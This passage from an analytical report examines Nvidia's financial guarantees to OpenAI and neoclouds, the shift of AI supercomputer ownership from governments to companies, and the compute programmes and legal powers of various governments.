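Most of the cut came from covering less of the site. The July proposal offered $25 billion per gigawatt for a 10-gigawatt campus, and the rate in the final deal is almost exactly the same. But the 10-gigawatt figure may have included power for cooling. In that case, it probably described the same eight gigawatts of computing load, and the support fell from about $31 billion per gigawatt to $25 billion. Nvidia can choose to support the rest of the campus later, which at the current rate would add more than $90 billion and bring the total close to $200 billion.

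The guarantee covers part of OpenAI's rent and power payments and a commitment about the site's residual value, according to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. It takes effect in stages between 2028 and 2030, as each data centre goes into service. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying the exposure then declines as OpenAI pays its rent. In November she added that arrangements for financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment must all be under way before the guarantee applies, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). SB Energy and its lenders therefore bear most of the risk that a building is never finished.

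The campus will use only Nvidia's chips, with limited exceptions. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*, describes this exclusivity as given in exchange for Nvidia's guarantee. Filling the first 4.25 gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $170 billion in revenue at Vera Rubin prices. At a gross margin of 72 per cent, that is $122 billion of gross profit, more than the guarantee could cost. Nvidia could also sell several later generations of chips to the same site over the 20 years.

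OpenAI has existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, which could grow to 16 if Nvidia supports the whole campus. Nvidia values the opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030. It seems to be counting all 16 gigawatts, because 12 would come to only $480 billion at $40 billion per gigawatt.

### How much Nvidia has guaranteed

Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's maximum exposure under its guarantees was $108.5 billion in August. The Ohio campus accounted for $105 billion of this, and leases by neoclouds and other AI cloud companies for the other $3.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that the maximum had risen to $118 billion by 25 October and that Nvidia had not yet paid anything under the guarantees. Since the limit for Ohio was still $105 billion, guarantees for other projects had grown from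 $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months.

Nvidia could owe the full $118 billion only if the guaranteed sites were built and its partners then defaulted almost immediately. That amount is less than two quarters of its current profits, though profits would presumably be much lower in a slump bad enough to cause such defaults. The $530 billion of "financial guarantees" in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* is a different figure, made up mostly of Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers.

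Nvidia said in August that it would also provide "selective credit enhancement" for nearly two gigawatts at another, unnamed frontier lab. On the same terms as in Ohio, that would add almost $50 billion to the total, but "selective" suggests that the support may cover much less.

Investors judged Nvidia riskier after the July reports about OpenAI, but still very unlikely to default. The annual cost of insuring $10 million of its debt against default rose from about $40,000 to $82,000, according to figures from Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. If creditors expected to recover 40 per cent of their money, the new price would imply about a 1.4 per cent chance of default a year.

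### The argument over circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular because Nvidia's money helps customers buy Nvidia's products. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit. Because it gets its $10 billion back, its shares in the lab have cost it only the $2.5 billion spent on production, which is an excellent deal if the lab succeeds. If the lab fails, Nvidia has in effect given away the chips, and the $10 billion of sales does not show that anyone else was willing to pay for them.

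Guarantees have a similar effect but require less cash. A lender that would have turned down OpenAI may approve a project that Nvidia guarantees, and Nvidia then counts the resulting chip sales as demand. The risk for investors is that demand looks stronger than it would be if customers had to raise all the money themselves. Chip makers and data-centre developers might then build too much.

Kress raised the criticism herself in August, saying, "We know some will call this circular financing." She argued that the labs were "once-in-a-generation companies" with fast-growing customer numbers, and that the risk was limited because Nvidia's chips can run almost any AI model and could go to other customers if a lab failed.

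The shortage of chips to rent suggests the labs want them for real work. But chips can be in use without earning enough to pay for themselves, especially when investors are covering the labs' losses. Huang said he had heard that data centres now earn back their cost in less than a year, but he gave no financial accounts to support this.

Nvidia's argument that chips can be moved to other customers is convincing if one lab fails while others are short of compute. It is much weaker if AI companies generally earn less than they expected, since the other customers would then have too many chips as well. The buildings are also harder to reuse than Nvidia suggests, because a new tenant would have to need several gigawatts of capacity in southern Ohio.

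Kress expected labs that receive support from Nvidia's balance sheet to contribute roughly a quarter of the company's business in the next fiscal year, or about $180 billion on Nvidia's growth forecast. She said the remaining chips would go to customers with investment-grade credit or to companies backed by such customers. Circular financing could therefore make demand look much stronger than it is, but it can't explain the whole boom.

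### Financing disputes and Huang's resignation

*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Kress became interim chief executive while remaining finance chief, according to the article. It says the announcement gave no reason for the resignation. It also reports that the board had said four days earlier that it would investigate Huang's relationship with a technology executive.

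Reuters reported at the same time, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Kress had pushed back as Huang took the company further into multibillion-dollar AI investments. The Information's *Interim Nvidia CEO Colette Kress Has Tried to Tame Nvidia’s Riskiest Bets* gave a similar account. The reduction of the Ohio guarantee is consistent with these reports, but it does not show who insisted on the change or why.

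The two executives had agreed in public. Kress defended the investments on the August call, with Huang beside her. Huang may also have had doubts, since Tom's Hardware reported that he had apparently begun to question whether Nvidia could keep reserving supplies on such a scale. The disagreement over investments is plausible, and more than one news organisation has reported it, but there is no good evidence that it led to his resignation.

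Kress told investors in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined in how we commit capital", according to CNA's *'Business as usual'* (2026). It was unclear how much she could change, because Nvidia had already signed the Ohio guarantee. She may also have been in charge only briefly, since EconoTimes was referring to Huang's return by 1 December.

### More owners, one supplier

Nvidia's financing seems to be bringing in more owners. In the quarter to October, customers other than hyperscalers bought 44 per cent of its data-centre products by value, up from about 31 per cent a year earlier, based on the growth rates in secwatch.observer's summary. Some of the new owners, such as Firebird in Armenia and Cassava Technologies in Africa, are in countries that had little AI compute before. Kress said that governments will give land and power to a local cloud company in ways they never would to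 a foreign hyperscaler.

The revenue guarantee could also let more organizations use the chips. A neocloud with Nvidia's contract no longer has to promise its whole site to a single large tenant, so it can keep some capacity for start-ups and universities. How often this happens will depend on the rents that smaller customers can pay. Many neoclouds may still prefer to rent to a hyperscaler, because doing so reduces their risk further.

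However, almost all of this new capacity runs on Nvidia's chips. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for its hardware, its guaranteed income and sometimes part of its share capital would take a considerable risk by ordering from AMD. Under the deal for the Ohio campus, OpenAI must fill one of its largest sites with Nvidia's products, even though it is developing its own chip. When the analyst Vivek Arya asked in August why Nvidia was funding labs that design competing chips, Huang replied that they would still need Nvidia's because its platform is available in every cloud and does every kind of AI work.

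Hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon depend less on Nvidia than neoclouds do, because they can pay for chips of their own design as well as Nvidia's. But each chip they buy adds to the holdings of companies that already own most of the world's compute. Without Nvidia's support, some neocloud projects would not exist, and hyperscalers would probably have bought many of the chips instead. Nvidia's financing makes ownership somewhat less concentrated, but it also makes the new owners more dependent on Nvidia. That dependence is likely to last longer than the wider ownership, because a neocloud can lose its chips to its lenders within months of a slump, while OpenAI's lease in Ohio runs for 20 years.

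## Why companies' holdings outgrew those of governments

Almost all the owners and borrowers in this market are companies, a fairly recent development. In June 2023 the most powerful known AI supercomputer was still the US Department of Energy's Frontier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies owned about 40 per cent of the computing power in a large sample of such machines in 2019 and about 80 per cent in early 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent, and the rest had mixed ownership.

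### How the researchers found and classed the machines

No public register of AI supercomputers exists, so Pilz and colleagues searched online for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster". They searched in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, and also country by country. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, which gave about 2,500 candidates. The researchers checked these by hand and added machines from published rankings and from papers about AI models.

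A machine qualified if its chips were suitable for training AI models, it stood on one campus, and it had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading machine when it opened. About 500 machines from 2019 onwards met these criteria. The ownership shares are based on the 470 machines, including some from before 2019, left after the researchers removed duplicates, doubtful reports and projects still being planned.

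In this classification, a machine is private if a company owns it and public if a government body or university does. It is mixed if it has owners from both sectors, or if a private project got more than 25 per cent of its money from a government. A company data centre with a 20 per cent government subsidy therefore counts as private. The classification does not depend on who uses a machine, so a company's machine is private even if a government agency rents all of it.

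### An eightfold shift in six years

The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, while that of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold. The ratio between them therefore rose by a factor of 2.7 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.42, each year. Over six years that compounds to

(2.7 ÷ 1.9)⁶ ≈ 8.2

By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22 per cent of the performance of xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Companies therefore led by about 4.5 to 1. Since the ratio had shifted eightfold in their favour, this implies that the public sector began with a lead of nearly 2 to 1.

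Small errors in the growth rates make a large difference over six years. The 90 per cent ranges for annual growth are 2.5 to 2.9 times for companies and 1.6 to 2.2 times for the public sector. The ratio of company to public computing power would only have doubled with the lowest company rate and the highest public rate, and would have grown 35-fold with the opposite extremes. Neither is likely. The shares of total computing power, which cover all the machines and not just the leaders, also support the middle estimate of an eightfold increase. Private compute rose from about two-thirds of public compute in 2019 to more than five times as much in 2025.

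### What the sample misses

The sample covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it includes 43 per cent of Meta's chips, but less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. Governments usually announce their machines, while companies often keep theirs secret from competitors.

The true public share in 2025 is therefore probably lower than 15 per cent. Suppose the sample contains 15 per cent of all capacity but half of public capacity. For every 100 units in the sample, there would be 667 worldwide, and governments and universities would own 30 of them, or less than 5 per cent.

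The 2019 figure has the same problem, because the data include hardly any of the many TPUs Google was already running. If companies were even more secretive in 2019 than in 2025, some of the apparent rise in their share came from better reporting. The researchers think the shift is too large to be explained by gaps in the data, which seems right, but the starting figure of 40 per cent is less certain than the direction of change.

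### Newer measurements

The dataset, now called *GPU Clusters*, was last updated in September 2025 (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). Evidence for later periods has to come from counts not designed to separate public from private owners.

Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres through satellite images and building permits. In late November 2026, the five largest sites it tracked by computing power all belonged to companies. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had about 1.1 million H100e, roughly 25 times as much as El Capitan. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with the 2.7-fold growth that Pilz and colleagues measured for company machines.

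In ownership estimates for the end of 2025, 17 per cent of the world's AI compute had no named owner. Governments and universities outside China could have owned at most that share, and most of it probably belonged to neoclouds. The full 17 per cent equals about 70 supercomputers the size of El Capitan.

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, is a poor guide to who holds AI computing power. Public research centres hold all of the top five places in the November 2026 edition, with China's LineShine first and El Capitan second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). But entry is voluntary, and a company would have to take its machine away from paying work to run the test. The test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but not much for AI. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have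 similar scores on it, although Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Experts told Reuters that LineShine's success may reflect China's wish to be self-sufficient more than its position in AI (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

TOP500 (2026) reported that only 27 machines on the November list were new, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres absorbing new hardware. The number could also have fallen partly because some companies no longer submit their machines.

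### Money from AI products

Pilz and colleagues attribute companies' growing share of computing power mainly to commercial demand. In 2019 the largest machines were used for scientific research. Then products such as GPT-3 and GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, showed that large models could make money. Investment paid for bigger machines, which produced better models, and those models attracted more users and investment. Government laboratories lack this cycle because even a successful simulation brings in no revenue to pay for the next computer.

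The timing is consistent with commercial demand being a cause. Frontier still held the record in mid-2023, and a Meta machine had overtaken it by mid-2024, after chatbots had become a large business. Meta's machine took the lead with fewer chips than Frontier (about 25,000 against 38,000) because its chips were newer. Colossus then pulled far ahead by using many more of these newer chips.

El Capitan has about 22 per cent as many chips as Colossus and 22 per cent of its performance, so the two machines' chips are about equally fast. The public sector had access to good chips but bought far fewer of them. El Capitan has only 1.6 times as many AI chips as Summit, the leading machine of 2019, while Colossus has seven times as many as Summit.

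Government and company budgets differ even more. Summit cost about $200 million and El Capitan, six years later, $600 million, an increase of about 20 per cent a year. Across the whole sample, the hardware cost of the leading machines nearly doubled every year, and Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, and national laboratories often get large discounts. But even at a third of the estimate, Colossus would have cost almost four times as much as El Capitan.

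Broader spending figures show the same imbalance. The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The two totals measure different things, and neither counts chip purchases, but different definitions are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

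"Revenue" is a slightly misleading name for this explanation, because much of the money came from investors who expected revenue later. Governments could also have afforded to compete, since Colossus cost about 0.1 per cent of what the US federal government spends in a year. But they had a few research programmes to support, while companies had hundreds of millions of users to serve and believed that a larger machine would pay for itself.

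### Budgets, tenders and Colossus

Public buyers are also slow. The Department of Energy called for bids for the El Capitan supercomputer in April 2018 and signed a $600 million contract with the manufacturer Cray in August 2019. In March 2020 it announced that AMD would supply the processors. Installation began in 2023, and the machine entered the TOP500 in first place in November 2024. Throughout those years the department depended on annual appropriations from Congress.

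xAI put Colossus 1 into a disused factory. Building the cluster took 122 days, according to OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*, a news brief. Epoch AI dates its first 100,000 H100e to 2 September 2024, so work must have begun around the start of May.

| | El Capitan | Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | US Department of Energy | xAI (now SpaceXAI) |
| Starting point | call for bids, April 2018 | building work, about May 2024 |
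| In operation | November 2024 | September 2024 |
| Time taken | 6 years 7 months | 122 days |
| AI chips | about 44,500 | 100,000 at first, 200,000 by February 2025 |
| Hardware cost | $600 million | about $7 billion for 200,000 chips (estimate) |

The comparison makes xAI look faster than it was, because the 122 days leave out the time it spent raising money, finding a site and waiting for chips. Epoch AI notes that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is a fairer benchmark for company projects. xAI was fast again with Colossus 2, which had no working chips at the end of February 2025 and over a million H100e 21 months later.

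Bidding under tender rules took 16 months, about a fifth of El Capitan's total delay. Most of the remaining five years passed because the department had ordered a machine based on a processor that AMD had yet to develop. A public buyer can move faster when it accepts chips already on sale. The department and AMD announced a smaller machine, Lux, in October 2025, and it was running by November 2026, when Amir (2026) reported its opening in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Thirteen months is slow compared with Colossus but well within the range for company projects.

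The budget rules probably matter more. US law generally forbids federal agencies to commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. A company's directors can approve an order before they have chosen a site or raised all the money, and if they misjudge demand, the shareholders bear the loss. An agency waiting for its appropriation therefore falls behind companies in Nvidia's queue. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Argonne National Laboratory was still asking industry for ideas about a 100,000-GPU centre. Colossus had reached that size almost two years earlier. Argonne also expects private investors to provide most of the money, so the centre might not count as public under the Pilz study's rules.

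However, a constant delay can't explain why the gap kept growing. Suppose companies and governments both increase their machines 2.7-fold a year, but governments always finish two years later. Companies would then stay ahead by a constant factor of 2.7², or about 7.3. For the gap to widen, public purchases must also grow more slowly, so money is still part of the explanation.

Delay does make a budget outdated, though. When the department signed the El Capitan contract in 2019, $600 million was about three times the cost of the leading AI supercomputer. By March 2025, a few months after El Capitan opened, $600 million was less than a tenth of the cost of the leading system. The officials who set the budget could not have known how much companies would be spending by then, and they had no easy way to multiply the budget once they knew.

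### How fast chips age

Performance per chip in the leading machines rose 1.6-fold a year, so a new chip is about ten times as fast as one bought five years earlier. An owner has to keep spending to stay up to date, which does not suit governments that fund a large computer as an occasional project.

Retiring old chips explains little of the change in ownership shares, because neither the private nor the public sector lost much computing power that way. If a company's computing power grows 2.7-fold a year, chips more than five years old make up less than 1 per cent of it. For the public sector, whose total grew 1.8-fold a year according to Epoch AI, the figure is about 5 per cent.

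Long gaps between purchases reduce a government's share far more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, a government that bought 1 per cent of the world's compute and then nothing else would have about 0.04 per cent after three years, even if every chip still worked. It would keep more of its share by making frequent smaller purchases than by buying one large machine every six years, but only if its budget grew about as fast as the market.

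### Renting instead of owning

Owning fewer chips than companies may not matter if governments can rent the computing power they need. OpenAI and Anthropic have built leading models on other companies' chips, and Pilz and colleagues note that public bodies can use private machines through the cloud. Renting also lets an agency start sooner and pay out of its annual budget, while the cloud company bears the loss in value as the chips age.

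Renting chips costs more than buying them if the need is permanent. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found that Blackwell chips rented for $3.30 an hour each on three-year contracts. At that rate, 10,000 chips would cost about $290 million a year, or $870 million over the term. Buying them in racks would cost $360 million to $490 million at the prices analysts gave for the first version of the racks. Rent also covers the building, power and staff, so the real difference is smaller, but a buyer would still own working chips after three years.

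A national government can afford such a bill, but universities usually can't. Pilz and colleagues say that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academic researchers. They cite a finding that academic institutions' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2023. Cloud computing was available throughout that period, so being able to rent chips clearly wasn't enough to keep academics at the frontier.

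The stronger arguments against governments renting computing power concern priority, secrecy and independence. If an agency suddenly needs far more capacity than it has reserved, such as in a crisis, it has to compete for it as a fast-growing lab does, unless the government has legal powers to go first.

When a government agency rents computing, the cloud company can see how much it uses and when, even if it can't read the data. The Department of Energy uses El Capitan mainly for classified work on nuclear weapons, which it is unlikely to run in an ordinary commercial data centre. But a cloud company can build an isolated site with vetted staff, as American companies already do for US intelligence agencies. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to avoid shared facilities, but a weaker reason for the government to own the chips.

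Independence is hardest for countries without large cloud companies of their own. About three-quarters of the computing power in the Pilz sample was in the United States, so a foreign government that rents large amounts of it will often depend on an American company and on American law. Ownership only partly solves this. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments could lose control of military AI, notes that a government may believe it controls a system that relies on a vendor's software, encryption keys or data centres abroad. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) likewise treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers.

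Renting and owning computing power differ most clearly when relations with the supplier break down. A renter can lose access as soon as the contract ends, or earlier if the supplier's government orders it. An owner that holds its own keys and can maintain its own software keeps its existing computing power, but will need a supplier again within a few years to avoid falling behind.

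## What governments are buying and what powers they hold

In 2025 and 2026, governments announced plans for several hundred thousand AI chips. Most of those chips have yet to arrive, and companies will own many of them. A government is certain to own the chips only if it buys the machine outright. It can also share a machine with a vendor that pays part of the cost, subsidise the rent that researchers and start-ups pay to private clouds, or give a local cloud company land and power and let it buy the chips.

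| Programme | Running or bought | Announced | Public money | Owner | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | El Capitan, about 44,000 H100e | 110,000 chips at Argonne, two systems at Los Alamos | $600 million for El Capitan | the department, perhaps with vendors at Argonne | weapons laboratories, scientists |
| EU AI factories | about 40,000 H100e | 15 new systems | €2.6 billion | EuroHPC JU and host countries | researchers, start-ups, small firms |
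| EU gigafactories | none | at least 600,000 chips | €1 billion of EU money committed | consortia led by companies | European users and global customers |
| UK AI Research Resource | about 6,000 H100e | 20-fold expansion by 2030 | £225 million for the larger machine | universities | researchers, small firms |
| India's AI mission | about 38,000 chips on offer (late 2025) | 20,000 more | about $1.2 billion, including other AI projects | private cloud companies | start-ups, researchers, public bodies |
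| South Korea | about 26,000 H100e, bought in 2025 | 50,000 chips for the state | about $1 billion | the state | universities, companies, national AI projects |

The four entries given in H100e add up to about 116,000. Anthropic rents more than twice as much at Colossus 1 alone.

### American laboratories and private money

El Capitan's 44,500 chips each have almost the same 8-bit speed as an H100. The Department of Energy bought the machine outright, but its newer plans rely more on vendors. In October 2025 it announced two systems at Argonne National Laboratory with Nvidia and Oracle (*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*). Solstice would have 100,000 Blackwell chips, or about 230,000 H100e, and Equinox would have 10,000. Nvidia expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. The department did not give a cost for the project or a delivery date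 for Solstice (E&E News, *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*).

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, says it is unclear who is paying for Solstice. He thinks Equinox is a section of Oracle's cloud inside Argonne's data centre, like the Lux machine that opened in November. If he is right, Oracle may own chips that the department describes as its own. Oracle also agreed to give the department immediate access to its computing resources, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

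The 100,000-GPU centre for which Argonne was seeking partners in July 2026 is probably a new version of the Solstice plan, since the laboratory, size and supplier are the same. Argonne estimates that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private investment, ten times what El Capitan cost, within 18 months. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that the laboratory also asked for organisations that might co-fund the centre or reserve time on it. Smith reports that Argonne describes the centre as dedicated to science, engineering and medicine. But investors will want a return, and may want part of it in computing time.

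The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency, plans two supercomputers at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

University researchers in the United States can apply to the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since January 2024. The pilot mostly shares out time on machines that federal agencies and companies already own, so it widens access without adding much to the public stock of AI chips.

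### Europe's AI factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers jointly for the EU and participating countries. Its largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and a top AI speed of 80 exaflops (80 billion billion operations a second), according to EuroHPC JU (2025). A GH200 contains the same processor as an H100, so JUPITER has about 24,000 H100e by chip count, but only about 20,000 by speed rating, because an H100 is rated at almost 4 petaflops on the same basis.

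The other machines are much smaller. EuroHPC JU's list of systems includes Leonardo in Italy, with 13,824 older Nvidia chips (about 5,000 H100e), and Arrhenius in Sweden, with 1,528 Grace Hopper chips. LISA, an upgrade to Leonardo that opened in June 2026, has 1,328 GPUs in 166 servers. Bulgaria's Discoverer has 32 GPUs. With MareNostrum 5 in Spain, LUMI in Finland and the rest, the total is around 40,000 H100e, a little less than El Capitan.

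The EU plans to add to this fleet through 19 "AI factories", centres that combine a supercomputer with training and technical help. The plan includes 15 new supercomputers, the largest with around 25,000 advanced chips, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). By the end of August 2026, EuroHPC JU had signed contracts to buy six of them, according to LUMI, the Finnish-hosted supercomputing project.

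The sixth contract, for LUMI-AI, shows how long joint purchases take. EuroHPC JU chose Finland as the host in December 2024, called for tenders in May 2025 and signed the contract in August 2026. Users should get the machine in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC JU will own it and pay half of the €387.8 million cost, while Finland and five partner countries pay the other half (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The two sides will share the computing time in proportion to what they paid. The machine is intended mainly for start-ups and small firms.

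Announcements about Europe often mix existing machines with future ones. NVIDIA (2026) counted 800 exaflops of its AI systems "deployed or announced" since the previous year. That could mean about 200,000 H100e if the total uses 8-bit speeds, or about 100,000 if it uses the faster 4-bit speeds that Nvidia often quotes for running models. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists France's Alice Recoque among machines already deployed, but EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gives 2027 as its expected date.

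### Gigafactories and the purchase of computing time

The EU has a much larger plan for "gigafactories", though it will not own them. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, gives 100,000 for every site, but the four smaller sites need only three times the capacity of Europe's leading AI factory. The minimums for all seven add up to 600,000 chips. If these matched Blackwell, they would provide about 1.4 million H100e, slightly more than Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

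The EU would contribute up to €500 million to each smaller site and €1 billion to each larger one, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. That comes to €5 billion, which member states would match. The Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. But the EU has committed only €1 billion so far. The other €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027, which member states have not yet agreed on.

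Public authorities promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than paying for the chips directly, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU's promise cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. For €4 billion of equipment, the EU could promise €680 million and member states the same, for a total of €1.36 billion, but the consortium would still have to raise the full €4 billion at the start. The promise works much like Nvidia's revenue guarantees to neoclouds, since lenders can count on some income, but the public gets computing time for its money.

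EuroHPC JU estimated in March that a gigafactory would cost €4 billion to €5 billion. That is plausible for 100,000 Blackwell chips at early rack prices, excluding the building, but it looks too low for newer chips. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 280 megawatts at the ratio of chips to power that Nvidia gives for the Ohio campus. It would cost about $17 billion at Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt. Consortia can choose cheaper chips, but their sites will then be further behind the frontier when they open.

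The timetable has already slipped. EuroHPC JU had planned the call for spring 2026, and Bertuzzi and Crofts warned in April that it might stall (*EU's AI 'gigafactories' project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks*, 2026). Bids for the larger sites were due on 3 December. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the smaller ones from November to 4 February 2027 so that countries could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Winners have up to 18 months to start operating, so few sites are likely to open before the second half of 2028.

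### Britain, India and South Korea

The UK's AI Research Resource began with two machines at universities. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge has about 1,000 Intel chips. Researchers and small firms can apply to use them free of charge. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the resource 20-fold by 2030, which would mean over 100,000 H100e. Private plans are on a similar scale. In September 2025 Nvidia and partners such as the neocloud Nscale announced plans for up to 120,000 company-owned Blackwell chips in Britain.

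India subsidises chip rental instead. Private cloud companies rent out chips at prices agreed with the government, which pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for approved users. By late 2025 the scheme listed about 38,000 chips, and a user could rent one for roughly 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour. The chips come from several designers and vary widely in speed, so the count is hard to convert to H100e. A listed chip may also be serving commercial customers when no approved user wants it. The government avoids owning hardware that ages, but it is left with no chips if a provider leaves the scheme.

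South Korea has relied on buying chips outright more than most countries. In 2025 its government spent about 1.46 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) on some 10,000 B200 and 3,000 H200 chips. Three Korean cloud companies house and run them for universities, businesses and national AI projects. That October Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to the country. Most were for four companies, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, and about 50,000 were for the government.

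### State-backed companies in the Gulf and China

In the Gulf, the state usually acts through companies. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, while G42 in the United Arab Emirates has a state fund among its shareholders and the country's national security adviser as chairman. In November 2025 the US government authorised each company to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At Blackwell speeds, that would be at least 80,000 H100e per company, though they may not receive that many. G42 is also building a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, an American lab, which would use the chips there. The first 200 megawatts, planned for 2026, could power about 100,000 chips.

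China's state-owned telephone companies run large data centres, and many local governments have built their own. Chinese press reports in 2025 described many of the local centres as mostly idle, often because officials had built them before finding customers. Some cities give start-ups vouchers that pay part of their computing bill. Private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance own a large part of China's roughly 1 million H100e.

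### What Nvidia counts as a sovereign sale

In August 2026 NVIDIA reported that its sovereign AI business had grown 35 per cent in a quarter and more than tripled in a year, but it gave no dollar figure. Kress told investors that most of these sales go through regional neoclouds, which usually own the chips, so the growth does not necessarily mean that governments are buying more chips themselves.

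The neoclouds Kress listed include Yotta and Neysa in India, GMI Cloud in Taiwan, Firmus in Australia and YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia. She also mentioned the private conglomerates LG and Hyundai in South Korea. In Japan, Nvidia is working with Noetra, which it calls the country's national AI company. Growth in sovereign sales is therefore weak evidence that states are catching up with companies as owners of AI chips.

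A government that supplies land or power can still get some control by making that support conditional on a share of the computing time, or on keeping data in the country. Without such terms, it has helped create a local company that may rent its chips to a foreign lab.

### Priority orders

Under the US Defense Production Act of 1950, a federal agency can put a priority rating on an order it needs for national defence. The supplier must normally accept the order and deliver it before unrated ones if necessary to meet the delivery date. The supplier can't charge the government more than it charges comparable customers, and the law protects it from claims by customers whose orders it delays. The Defense Department places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies.

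Suppose Nvidia has promised its next 100,000 chips to cloud companies when a government agency places a rated order for 20,000. The agency gets its 20,000 first, and the cloud companies share the remaining 80,000. At $40,000 a chip, the agency still needs $800 million and a building with enough power. The rating does not increase the supply of chips, and it does not bind TSMC in Taiwan or the Korean memory makers.

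The US government is not publicly known to have used a Defense Production Act priority rating to get AI chips ahead of commercial buyers. But ratings on individual contracts attract little notice, and computers for nuclear weapons work could qualify for one. The act also covers services, so an agency could probably put a rating on a contract to rent compute.

For AI chips, the government has used a different part of the act, its information-gathering powers. An October 2023 order by President Biden required companies to report very large computing clusters, including their location and capacity. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

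The EU's 2023 Chips Act gives the Commission a similar power in a declared supply crisis, but only over certain factories in Europe. None of them makes leading AI chips, so the power would be of little use in a shortage like the current one.

### Land, electricity and requisition

Governments have used their control of land and electricity more than any other power. When the Department of Energy announced the Argonne machines, it cited President Trump's order to speed up federal permits for data centres. Other governments have used this control to hold projects back. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting them around Dublin. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites drawing 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency.

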